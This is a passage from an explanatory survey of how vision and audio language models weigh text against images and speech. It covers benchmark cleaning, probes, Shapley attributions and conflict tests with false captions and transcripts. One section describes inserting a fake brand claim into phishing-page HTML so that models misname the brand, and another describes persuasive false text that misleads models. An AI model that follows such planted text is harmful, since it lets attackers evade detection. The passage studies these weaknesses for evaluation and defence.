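The counts also contradict one of the paper's main claims, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points when they were added. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. Gemini-3-Pro had the highest accuracy with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. It may have relied more on the images than the other models did, or declined to answer more often when they were missing.

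### Clues in the questions

Asadi and colleagues tested how much the wording of a benchmark's questions can reveal about the answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, the model outperformed every frontier multimodal model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions.

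The small model had an advantage over the doctors because it was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind. Its success shows that patterns in the questions and options predict the answers on this benchmark. The frontier models did worse, so its success is not evidence that they used those patterns.

Benchmark builders often look for clues that let a model answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with silently leaving the image out. GPT-5.1's accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. Filtering questions by asking a model to guess will therefore miss some that it can answer without the image.

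Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two distinct ways, and that when it behaves as if an image were present, it uses hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess. But the guessing prompt also asked the model to write down a reason for its choice, so the two prompts differed in more than the mention of the missing image. In another of their tests, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model may have learned the style or content of particular benchmarks from public data.

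### Filtering a benchmark with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on questions that need the image:

1. Run every model on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove the questions that it can answer too.
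4. Run all the models on the remaining questions with images.

They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, without the optional step. It removed roughly three quarters of each benchmark, leaving 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

Lucky guesses would account for much of that loss. If three models guess independently on four-option questions, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%. B-Clean would therefore remove 58% of the questions from a benchmark whose text gave no clues to the answers. With five options, it would remove 49%. Repeating the run without images and removing only the questions that a model gets right every time would keep more of the questions that need the image.

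The remaining questions are also unusual, because all three models gave a wrong answer or none from the text alone. GPT-5.1 had the images both times, but its accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the filtered one, below the 20% or so expected from random guessing. Some of these questions may be hard or have faulty answer keys, but a score below chance suggests that the model often followed misleading text instead of the image, which the mirage score could not have shown.

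Gemini-2.5-Pro shows the opposite pattern on MMMU-Pro. Its accuracy was 68.0% on the full benchmark and 68.2% on the filtered one, where it had failed every question without the image. It must therefore have used the images for most of its correct answers on the filtered benchmark, although its mirage score of 0.73, the highest of the three models on MMMU-Pro, might suggest that it hardly used them.

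### Whether the model used an image it had

A model that scores well without images may still use them when they are present and reach the same answer it would have given without them. On questions with predictable answers, accuracy can barely distinguish this model from one that ignores images.

Ahmed and colleagues express the difficulty in terms of information. Let H(A | Q) be the average uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) the uncertainty that remains once the image is known too. The image's contribution is the difference:

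I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average log loss than the best possible model that uses it. The difference is exactly the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known (the conditional mutual information). If 90% of the answers to a type of yes/no question are "yes" and the image always settles the answer, the difference is 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split.

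In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested, including pathology slides and scanned documents, the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points, depending on the domain. Where the gain is small, a removal test has almost no power to detect whether a model reads its images.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs inside the network that a model has ignored an image it was given. The researchers ran two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, with and without each image. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like". If the reply without the image said that the question could not be answered, they labelled the reply with the image "non-mirage-like". They set aside ambiguous cases.

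A classifier trained to detect whether a model used the image might instead learn to recognise the question's topic. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues paraphrased each question four times and kept only the cases where rewording changed the label. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, on the resulting pairs. On radiology questions from VQA-RAD, a linear probe identified the label 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

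The evidence is weaker on the other two benchmarks. Qwen's probes reached only 58% on MMMU-Pro and 57% on MedXpertQA. Ovis's probe reached 68% on MedXpertQA, but a basic classifier that used only the words of the reply reached 67%. Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image did far better, reaching up to 97% on VQA-RAD. But the labels came from comparing the replies with and without the image, so part of that success follows from how the labels were made.

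The contrast between benchmarks led Ben-Levi and colleagues to propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text and makes no use of visual information. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they compare the model's probability for the correct answer a* after reading the question Q with its probability after a bare prompt, "What is the answer?":

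PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | bare prompt)

For Ovis, this Prior Harnessing Index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Giving Ovis a VQA-RAD question on its own therefore tended to make the correct answer less likely. Most mirage-like replies on that benchmark were also to questions that a person could not answer without the image. Text clues therefore explain these replies poorly, which leaves open the possibility that the model imagined a picture.

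Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis, and they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. Their labels have the same weakness as the removal test, because a model that uses an X-ray to confirm its initial guess can give the same reply as one that ignores the X-ray.

### Removing tokens in many combinations

Removing a whole image gives one number per question. MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2023 for models that score how well a sentence matches a picture, removes smaller pieces in many combinations. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The Shapley value of a token is the average change in the output's probability when that token joins the others, taken over all the orders in which the tokens could arrive. For token j among N tokens,

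φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other tokens, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the probability of the output when the model receives only the tokens in S.

Treating the text and the image each as a single unit makes the calculation short. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.1 with neither input, 0.5 with the text alone, 0.2 with the image alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the text raises the probability by 0.4 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.55. Adding the image raises it by 0.1 or 0.4, so the image's value is 0.25. The text's share of the total is 0.55/0.80, or 69%. A test that only removes the image would measure just the fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

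Parcalabescu and Frank extended the method to models that generate text. For each output token, they compute the Shapley values of all the input tokens and divide each by the sum of their absolute values. They average these ratios over the whole output, then add up the absolute values for each modality. They cut the image into about as many patches as there are text tokens, typically 36, so that neither modality has an advantage in numbers. This still leaves more than 10²¹ combinations of input tokens, so the Shapley values have to be estimated from a sample.

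Their 2024 study covered four models with 7 billion parameters each. On 100 questions from VQAv2, the text's share was 85% for mPLUG-Owl3, 87% for BakLLaVA, 89% for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and 97% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. These shares fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained their answers, and the drop was larger when the models reasoned before answering than when they explained afterwards. Earlier models that only scored how well a picture matched a sentence had been more balanced.

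MM-SHAP works with probabilities, so it can detect the use of an image even when the answer is wrong. Its shares are hard to interpret, though, because the text includes the instructions and the question, without which there is nothing to answer. In the example above, the text had a share of 69% even though the image raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. A model with a text share of 85% can therefore still be using the image substantially, and the method does not specify what share would be right. The comparisons between tasks are more informative because they show the same model using the image to different degrees.

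### Newer models and questions that resist guessing

Some 2026 benchmarks give models much less usable information when the image is missing. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost 34 to 61 points on the basic questions when the images were removed. The researchers did not test proprietary models this way because of the cost.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, several of them proprietary, on 960 questions from ten benchmarks. They reduced every question to two options. Six models, including GPT-6 Luna, outscored people who read the question first and then looked at the image for as long as they wanted. But guessing gets half of such questions right on average. Restoring the original answer options on 192 of the questions cut the expected score for guessing to about 25% and lowered the models' accuracy by 18 to 26 points and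 people's by 16 to 21.

Open-ended questions make lucky answers rarer. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, wrote 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1% correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6% correctly with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it answered 67 questions correctly at least once in three attempts, but only 4 of those all three times.

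The 6.6% score is probably too low, because the prompt for that run told the model not to guess if it lacked information. The wording of such a prompt can change the score, as GPT-5.1's results on explicit guessing showed. Even so, the questions clearly require the picture or video, and GPT-6 Astra uses it.

The reason it still fails on nearly half of them is less clear. Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 sort the models' errors by cause, and it attributed 53% to misreading something visible and 41% to missing something the scene only implied. But Claude was given only the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, so it could not reliably distinguish a model that misread the picture from one that followed a prior.

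Scientific images are another hard case. *VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lets models enlarge, crop and measure the images with code, and requires them to answer each of 161 questions correctly three times. Gemini 4 Carbon led in early November with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%. The repetition makes lucky guesses unlikely to count, since a one-in-four guess would succeed three times in a row less than 2% of the time. But a model whose prior favours the correct answer could give it all three times without using the image, so repetition cannot replace a run without the images.

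A model can view an image many times and still use the wrong part of it, as one of the published attempts also shows. The task was to estimate the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, marked "22", from its height in the image. Grok 4.7 viewed images 20 times and answered 50–70 kilodaltons instead of 40–50. It seems to have measured the position of the printed label and its arrow instead of the spot's.

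## Tests that set images against text

A model can use an image when nothing contradicts it but follow the text when the two conflict. A removal test cannot detect this because it never presents conflicting inputs. Conflict tests, such as the pizza question with its false caption, show which input the model follows when they disagree.

### Controls

When a model is given an image and a text together, its answer shows which one it relied on only if each alone would lead it to a different answer. If the model answers "broccoli" from the image alone and also from the text alone, the same answer to both together could have come from either. Researchers therefore also test the model on each input separately, and score only the questions on which those two answers differ.

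Models can favour a listed option for its position, so the order of the options also matters. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, asked each two-option question in both orders and averaged the results. They measured preference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the text answer's probability to the image answer's. Suppose a model's log-odds shift by 0.5 towards the text and by 1 towards whichever option comes first. They are 1.5 with the text's answer first and −0.5 with it second, and their average is 0.5, the preference for the text without the effect of position.

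The prompt must be worded just as carefully, because it determines whether the model's choice can be wrong. The question "What is in the picture?" makes the image the right source, so following a conflicting caption is an error. If the prompt presents a picture and a text as two pieces of evidence without indicating which to trust, neither choice is wrong, and the test measures only preference.

A model may also repeat the text's claim because its prior already favours that answer. To test this, Basavaraj and Chandel matched their items in mirrored pairs. If one item has a picture of a cat and a text about a dog, its partner has a picture of a dog and a text about a cat. A model that answers "dog" both times is following neither source consistently. The four open models they tested gave the same answer to both items in 28 to 41% of the pairs. LLaVA-1.6 followed the text in both items of 40.9%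 of pairs and gave the same answer twice in another 40.6%. Half of the answers in that second group match the text by coincidence, so a test without mirrored pairs would have shown LLaVA-1.6 following the text about 61% of the time.

Mirrored pairs are hard to build for unusual scenes, where the false text often describes what people would expect to see. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) instead keeps the picture and question fixed and changes only the text. One version omits the text to measure how often the model gives the expected answer without it.

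### The text preference ratio

Deng and colleagues, who devised the pizza test, gave ten models 5,500 questions from four tasks. They took 1,000 questions each from VQAv2 (everyday photographs), DocVQA (scanned documents) and MathVista (mathematics problems with figures), and 2,500 from a task on recognising the brand behind a web page. Each question came with three kinds of text:

- matching text, which supports the right answer
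- corrupted text, which supports a wrong one
- irrelevant text, a random passage from Wikipedia

For the first three tasks, GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted texts with similar sentence structures. As a check, the researchers ran three of the models on the texts without the pictures. On VQAv2, GPT-4o answered 90% of the questions correctly from the matching text, 18% from the corrupted text and 19% from the irrelevant text.

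To measure which source a model follows, they take the questions on which its picture-only and text-only answers differ. Let p_text be the share of these on which its answer with both inputs equals the text-only answer, and p_image the share on which it equals the picture-only answer. The text preference ratio is

TPR = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

The table gives the results on VQAv2.

| Model | Accuracy, picture only | Accuracy with corrupted text | TPR, matching text | TPR, corrupted text |
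|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 49.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 69.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 13.2% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 89.2% | 52.4% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 88.3% | 59.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 79.1% | 67.6% |
| Phi-3.5 | 75.7% | 35.2% | 79.5% | 74.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.0% | 37.6% | 86.5% | 74.4% |
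| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 86.7% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 86.3% | 85.5% |

A high ratio with matching text is not a fault, because that text is usually right. The gap between the last two columns is more informative. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o followed the text about 40 percentage points more often when it was accurate than when it was false, so their answers must have depended on something besides the text, either the picture or what they had learned in training. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed accurate and false text equally often.

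The ratio can understate the effect of text because it leaves out answers that match neither of the single-input answers. Corrupted text lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by 35 points, yet its ratio was only 29.2%. A model that followed the text on 20 questions, followed the picture on 50 and answered something else on 30 would have a similar ratio of 20/70, or 29%. Deng and colleagues counted only exact matches, so some of Qwen's unclassified answers may have followed the text in different words. Matching text raised its accuracy to 92.8% while its ratio was 13.2%, which also suggests it used the text more often than the ratio indicates.

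Scanned documents separated the models even further. With corrupted text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on DocVQA fell from 53.6% to 10.0%, while Claude Sonnet's fell from 87.0% to 84.6%. Even the two most resistant models relied more on false text in mathematics, where the ratio was 29.1% for Claude Sonnet and 49.0% for GPT-4o. This is partly reasonable, because both models got more than 40% of the MathVista problems wrong from the picture alone, and a model doesn't have to derive a result that the text already states.

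### What shifts the preference

Instructions had little effect. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Telling LLaVA-NeXT-7B to focus on the image raised its accuracy with corrupted text from 28.7% to 34.3%, still far below the 79.5% it reached without any text.

Larger models followed false text somewhat less often. The ratio with corrupted text fell from 85.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT to 67.6% in the 34-billion-parameter version. But the gap between the ratios for matching and corrupted text reached 12 points at 13 billion parameters and did not grow at 34 billion. The largest model followed both kinds of text less often but was no better at telling them apart. On scanned documents, its ratio was still 82.7%.

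Unhelpful text changes a model's answers more often when it resembles the question. The random Wikipedia passages rarely changed answers on VQAv2. When Deng and colleagues instead used a search algorithm to find the passage that best matched the wording of each question, Molmo-7B-D's ratio rose above 10%, although the passages had nothing to do with the pictures. This matters for systems that search for documents and add them to the prompt, because search favours passages that match the question.

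The order of the inputs also matters. Phi-3.5 favoured all three kinds of text more strongly when the text came before the image. Deng and colleagues tested order only in this model, but their result means that comparisons between models can be misleading if the prompt templates place the image differently.

### Fake brands on phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's site. A model can help detect it by naming the brand the page presents, so that the page's address can be compared with that brand's official one. Deng and colleagues gave the models a screenshot of the page and the text from its HTML, to which they had added a claim that this was the official page of "MobrisPremier", an invented brand. If a model answers "MobrisPremier", there is no official address to compare, and the page goes undetected.

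Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-7B lost at most about 3 points. These small losses are weaker evidence than they seem that the three models relied on the screenshot, because the original page text stayed in the prompt after the inserted claim. In the paper's example, that text still mentions Adobe, the correct answer, so a model could reject the fake brand without using the screenshot.

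Irrelevant text lowered some models' accuracy more than the fake brand did. When random Wikipedia sentences replaced the HTML, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 16.3%, and Phi-3.5's from 84.4% to 16.4%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's ratio in this condition was about 70%, so it mostly gave the answer it would have given from the Wikipedia sentences alone. The prompt required a brand name even if the model was unsure, and the model may have picked one from the passage.

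### Noticing the contradiction

Often the best reply to conflicting evidence is to point out the conflict. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan measured how often models do this, using 500 photographs with questions from VQAv2. For each photograph, GPT-4o wrote one description that agreed with it about the answer and one that contradicted it. In one item, the question is what a person is doing, and the false description is of someone snowboarding. DALL-E 3 then generated an image from each contradictory description, so the researchers could test conflicts between two texts, two images, or an image and a text on the same question.

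GPT-4o also judged whether each reply revealed that the evidence conflicted. At the extremes, models detected about 90% of conflicts within one modality and 3% of conflicts across two. These figures must come from different models or settings, because the paper gives the largest drop as 65%. The gap appeared in all three vision-language models tested: GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian.

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan attribute the gap to the offset in attention scores described earlier, but their method of judging replies may have widened it. The judge counted a conflict as detected if the reply showed that different pieces of evidence suggested different answers. A model given two photographs may describe each in turn, which would meet this criterion even if the model had not compared them. With one photograph and one text, the standard prompt introduced them as "visual and textual descriptions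 of a scene", which encourages a single answer.

Two other prompts reduce this concern. One instructed the model to report any conflict, and the other asked directly whether the pieces of evidence would give the same answer. Both improved detection overall, but models still did worse when the conflict was between modalities, so a habit of describing pictures one by one can't be the full explanation.

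### Asking for one source by name

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired images with false captions, such as a photograph of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked the model either what the image showed or what the caption said. They also gave the model each source alone. The mismatched pairs test whether a model can keep its sources apart when the prompt names one, which is a different ability from deciding which source to trust.

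InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked for the caption than when asked about the image, so they clearly favoured the image. Difficulty probably doesn't explain this, because repeating a short caption should be easier than recognising an object. The models may have had little training in reporting captions, since most training questions for such models are about the picture. LLaVA-1.5 favoured the text on two of the five datasets, one of general objects and one of bird colours.

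Whether Qwen2.5-VL favoured the image or the caption depended on the image set. On Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, it correctly reported what the image showed 91.7% of the time and what the caption said 86.0% of the time. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels square, the figures were 34.5% for the image and 98.3% for the caption. Most wrong answers in the study matched the other source, so the model often answered questions about the image with what the caption said.

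The two studies agree more than Hua and colleagues suggest when they say their results qualify the claim that models have blind faith in text. Deng and colleagues asked only about images, so their test could show a model wrongly following text but never one wrongly following an image.

### Preference and the strength of the evidence

Qwen2.5-VL's results on tiny images leave it unclear whether a model that follows the text is biased or just cannot see the image well. Basavaraj and Chandel compare each model with an ideal observer, which combines evidence from independent sources by adding their log-odds. If the image alone favours its answer by log-odds of 2 and the text alone favours the opposite answer by 1, the observer should favour the image's answer by 1.

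They estimated how heavily each model weighted the evidence from each source. They based the strength of that evidence on the model's own answers when it received only that source. A ratio of text weight to image weight above 1 means the model gives text too much influence.

| Model | Odds of following the text in a conflict | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.72 | 1.23 |
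| LLaVA-0.5B | 2.71 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| InternVL3 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

LLaVA-1.6 favoured the text over the image by nearly four to one but overweighted it by only 23%. Much of its apparent text bias therefore arose because the text was clearer to the model than the image. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than the text but weighted the two almost equally.

A model with a good weighting in this sense can still make mistakes. When a retrieved document contained false information, Qwen2-VL changed 48% of the answers it had got right with an accurate document, and even InternVL3 changed 35%.

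### What the 2026 tests changed

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Tests published in 2026 include newer models but use different tasks, so only comparisons within a study can show whether the preference has shifted. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash leaned towards text less than the older Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma3-4B. But with undamaged inputs, Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the image on scanned documents and towards the text on photographs of real-world scenes. Slightly blurring the documents, whose fine print soon becomes unreadable, made it lean towards the text on those too.

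*Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) found the same dependence on the task in larger commercial models. The researchers labelled the inputs Source A and Source B, swapped the labels between items, and did not tell the models which to trust. In one task, the image showed a printed arithmetic problem and the text gave a different problem. In the other, a chart and a written report supported different answers to the same question. GPT-5.6-Luna followed the text in 60% and 66% of its classifiable answers in two runs of the arithmetic task. On the charts, it followed the report in only 3.5%, even after the researchers slightly blurred the chart. Gemini-3.5-Flash followed the report in 14.4%. Both models did little or no reasoning before answering, so they might choose differently in ordinary use.

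Ghosh and colleagues mainly studied how far a model shifts when one source becomes hard to read. They blurred the images and deleted or replaced up to 35% of the characters in the text. On arithmetic, five of six small open models moved away from damaged text more strongly than from damaged images. On charts, all six moved away more strongly from damaged images, even when a picture of a plain table replaced the chart. But the two tasks differ in several ways. In the chart task, for example, the written report gives the relevant number outright, while the model has to locate it in the chart.

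On arithmetic, GPT-5.6-Luna switched to the readable source almost every time, which is sensible behaviour. It moved 61 points towards the image when the text was unreadable and 32 points towards the text when the image was unreadable. This difference looks like the same pattern, but it mostly reflects the model's initial preference for text. The model already preferred the text 60 to 66% of the time, so it could move only another 34 to 40 points in that direction, and both shifts were close to the maximum.

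Other 2026 results show that false text still misleads many models. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used persuasive false text to contradict clear images. After one round of persuasion, the performance of 11 models fell by more than 48% on average. Some of that drop may come from deference to an insistent user, which a caption would not provoke. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) put a false count of objects in the prompt and found that models stopped correcting the error as the true number grew. That fits the pattern with blurred documents, where text gains influence as the picture becomes harder to read.

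On chest X-rays, misleading text was more likely than misleading images to steer models to a particular false label. *MC-CXR* (2026) tested ten models. When misleading text changed a model's answer, the new answer was the false label suggested by the text in 74.6% of cases. When misleading images changed the answer, it matched the label suggested by the image in only 17.6% of cases. Text has an advantage because it states a label explicitly, so the difference need not come from a preference for text as such.

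### False text inside the picture

Text can also appear within the image, such as on a street sign or shopfront. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to estimate where photographs were taken. They edited the signs in 5,111 scenes to make four more versions of each: one without the text, one with text that suited the place, one with unrelated text, and one with a place name from another continent. The false place names raised the median error from 282 km on the original photographs to 1,347 km.

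Li and colleagues also measured how far each guess was from the false place, where they could locate it, because a larger error alone does not show that a model followed the sign. Depending on the model, 6.5 to 20.1% of guesses fell within 50 km of the false place. The share was 8.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.8% for GPT-5.4. Every model's guesses moved towards the false place on average, but only 45 to 61% of individual guesses did, so a minority of very large shifts produced much of the average.

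Unrelated text also raised the error, by 959 km over the version without text, compared with 1,577 km for false place names. But it was not a neutral control, because the instructions for generating it asked for a different language or script, and a sign in Thai is itself evidence about location. Relying on signs is also often right, since all 20 models located the original photographs more accurately than the versions without text.

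Larger models were not always more resistant to misleading text. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL located the original photographs better than the 30-billion version, but its estimates fell near the false place 16.9% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the smaller model. Detecting the conflict did not reliably improve location estimates either. When Li and colleagues asked two models to compare the text with the scene, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 14.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o mini 32.8%, yet Gemini's location estimates were far better. A prompt that warned of possible conflicts raised Gemini's detection rate to 49.0% and lowered GPT-4o mini's to 19.3%, and neither model improved in both detection and location accuracy.

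## Tests with speech, sound and video

A test can give a model the same sentence as a recording or as text, changing the form of the evidence but not its content. Billa (2026) uses this method in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* to ask whether models follow text because it is more informative or because it is text.

### Speech against a false transcript

Billa's dataset, ALME, has 57,602 items in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. Each pairs a short recording with a transcript that has one element wrong: a number, an adjective, a time or a "not". In one item, the speaker says "his three daughters", the transcript has "his two daughters", and the model must choose between "three" and "two". The prompt warns that the transcript may be incorrect and tells the model to answer from the recording, so answering "two" is an error and not just a preference for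 the text.

The text dominance ratio (TDR) is the share of valid answers that match the transcript:

TDR = answers matching the text / (answers matching the text + answers matching the audio)

As a control, Billa replaced each recording with a transcript made by Whisper, a speech recognition model. The model under test then had to choose between two texts, with the same cues about which one to trust. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript 16.6% of the time when it conflicted with the recording and 1.6% of the time when it conflicted with Whisper's transcript. For GPT-4o, the figures were 23.2% and 0.9%. Both models can evidently follow the instruction, but they do so less reliably when the trusted source is a recording.

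The control covers only the 53,747 items in which Whisper got the key element right, so it leaves out some recordings that are hard to understand. Their exclusion cannot explain the difference, because even if both models had followed the false text on all 3,855 excluded items, the ratio on the remaining items would still be about 11% for Gemini and about 18% for GPT-4o.

### Recognising speech and weighing it

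Poor recognition of the recording might explain why the models follow the transcript. With the audio alone, Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 92.7%. Since guessing is right half the time, these error rates are consistent with guessing on about 5.6% of items for Gemini and 14.6% for GPT-4o. If the models always followed the transcript on those items, poor recognition would account for a third of Gemini's ratio and more than 60% of GPT-4o's. For the two open models that Billa tested, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, it could account for about 70%.

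| Model | Accuracy, audio only | TDR, all languages | TDR, English | TDR, Japanese | TDR, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 30.2% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 11.3% | 30.2% | 42.8% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% | 39.2% | 55.1% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 56.2% |

Gemini's results by language are the best evidence that recognition errors are not the only cause. From audio alone, it was nearly as accurate in Chinese (96.2%) as in English (97.7%), yet it followed the false transcript four times as often in Chinese. No native speaker checked the Chinese items, but faulty questions are an unlikely explanation, because the ratio stayed below 2% in every language when both sources were text. Qwen2-Audio showed the opposite pattern, with higher ratios in the European languages.

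The order of the inputs explains some of Qwen2-Audio's result. ALME's prompts put the recording before the transcript. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ALME items with synthetic speech and tried both orders. Qwen2-Audio gave the text's answer about 70% of the time when the text came last, but 47 to 50% when it came first. Ultravox gave the text's answer 56 to 66% of the time across both orders.

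### Changing the prompt and the weights

Billa also varied the prompt for Gemini on the English and Japanese items. The standard prompt gave a ratio of 19.0%. Describing the transcript as "deliberately corrupted" lowered the ratio to 3.8%, and telling the model to ignore the transcript completely lowered it to 7.9%. Asking the model to transcribe the recording before answering raised it to 33.0%.

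Billa concludes that the weight the model gives the text matters more than how it processes the audio, but other explanations are possible. If the prompt reveals that someone has altered the transcript, the model can pick the option that the transcript doesn't support, without using the recording. Running the same prompt with correct transcripts would show whether it does. The transcribe-first prompt left out one of the standard prompt's two warnings, and the model may have just copied the false transcript.

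Billa compared fine-tuning Ultravox's audio projector with fine-tuning its language model. The training data contained altered numbers and adjectives, and half of the examples had correct transcripts. The test used altered times and negations.

| Version of Ultravox | TDR | Accuracy, audio only | Accuracy, audio and correct transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Projector trained | 75.9% | 53.8% | 84.5% |
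| Language model trained | 25.5% | 56.3% | 86.2% |

Billa concludes that the weighing of sources happens mainly in the language model. But the middle column shows that both trained versions did little better than guessing from audio alone, so the version with the trained projector may follow the transcript because it no longer understands the speech.

The version with the trained language model is harder to explain. Its answers followed the recording in about three quarters of conflicts, although it could barely answer from a recording alone. Every training example included a transcript, so it may have done badly without one because the prompt was unfamiliar. It may also have learned to reject the transcript whenever the prompt contained the warning. That shortcut would have worked if the training prompts, like ALME's test prompts, included the warning only when the transcript was false.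 The improvement was also mostly limited to European languages, where the ratio fell to between 8 and 14%. In Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, it stayed near 50%. The text-only control and Gemini's results in Chinese are therefore stronger evidence of a weighing problem than the fine-tuning is.

### The text influence rate

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *When Audio and Text Disagree*, also tested sounds other than speech. Their benchmark, MCR-BENCH, has 3,000 samples from three tasks: answering questions about everyday sounds, recognising emotions in dialogue from the series *Friends*, and classifying non-verbal vocal sounds. Each recording comes with a true, a false and an irrelevant description. The prompt includes a note that the description may be inaccurate and leaves the model to decide how to use it.

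For false descriptions, the text influence rate measures how often adding the description turned an answer that was right from the audio alone into a wrong one. The paper's formula divides by all samples, but its results fit only if it divides by the answers that were right at first. Qwen2-Audio got 87.5% of the questions about everyday sounds right from the audio alone, so at most 87.5% of all its answers could have become wrong, yet its reported rate is 98.3%.

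The text influence rate measures how often text overturns a correct answer, while the text dominance ratio measures how often the final answer matches the text. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions from the audio and gets 60 right. False text then turns 30 of those 60 answers wrong, and the 40 answers that were already wrong stay wrong. The text influence rate is 30/60, or 50%, but the text dominance ratio is 70/100, or 70%, because the 40 answers that were already wrong also match the text.

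False descriptions reduced Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on everyday sounds from 87.5% to 1.5%. The accuracy of Audio-Flamingo2, the most resistant of the seven models, fell from 68.0% to 35.3%. Several models dropped to zero on emotion recognition, but this is weaker evidence of bias. No model got more than half of the emotions right from the audio alone, so relying on a description was reasonable.

Qwen2-Audio's text influence rate is much higher than its ratio of 63.2% on ALME. The false descriptions may explain more of this gap than the prompts do, since many state the wrong answer outright, such as "There are no people speaking". Only ALME's prompt told the model to trust the audio, but that is probably not the main reason for the gap. When Wang, Deng and colleagues tried a similar instruction, telling the model to prioritise the audio, its accuracy with false descriptions rose only to 1.8%.

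### Spoken words against other sounds

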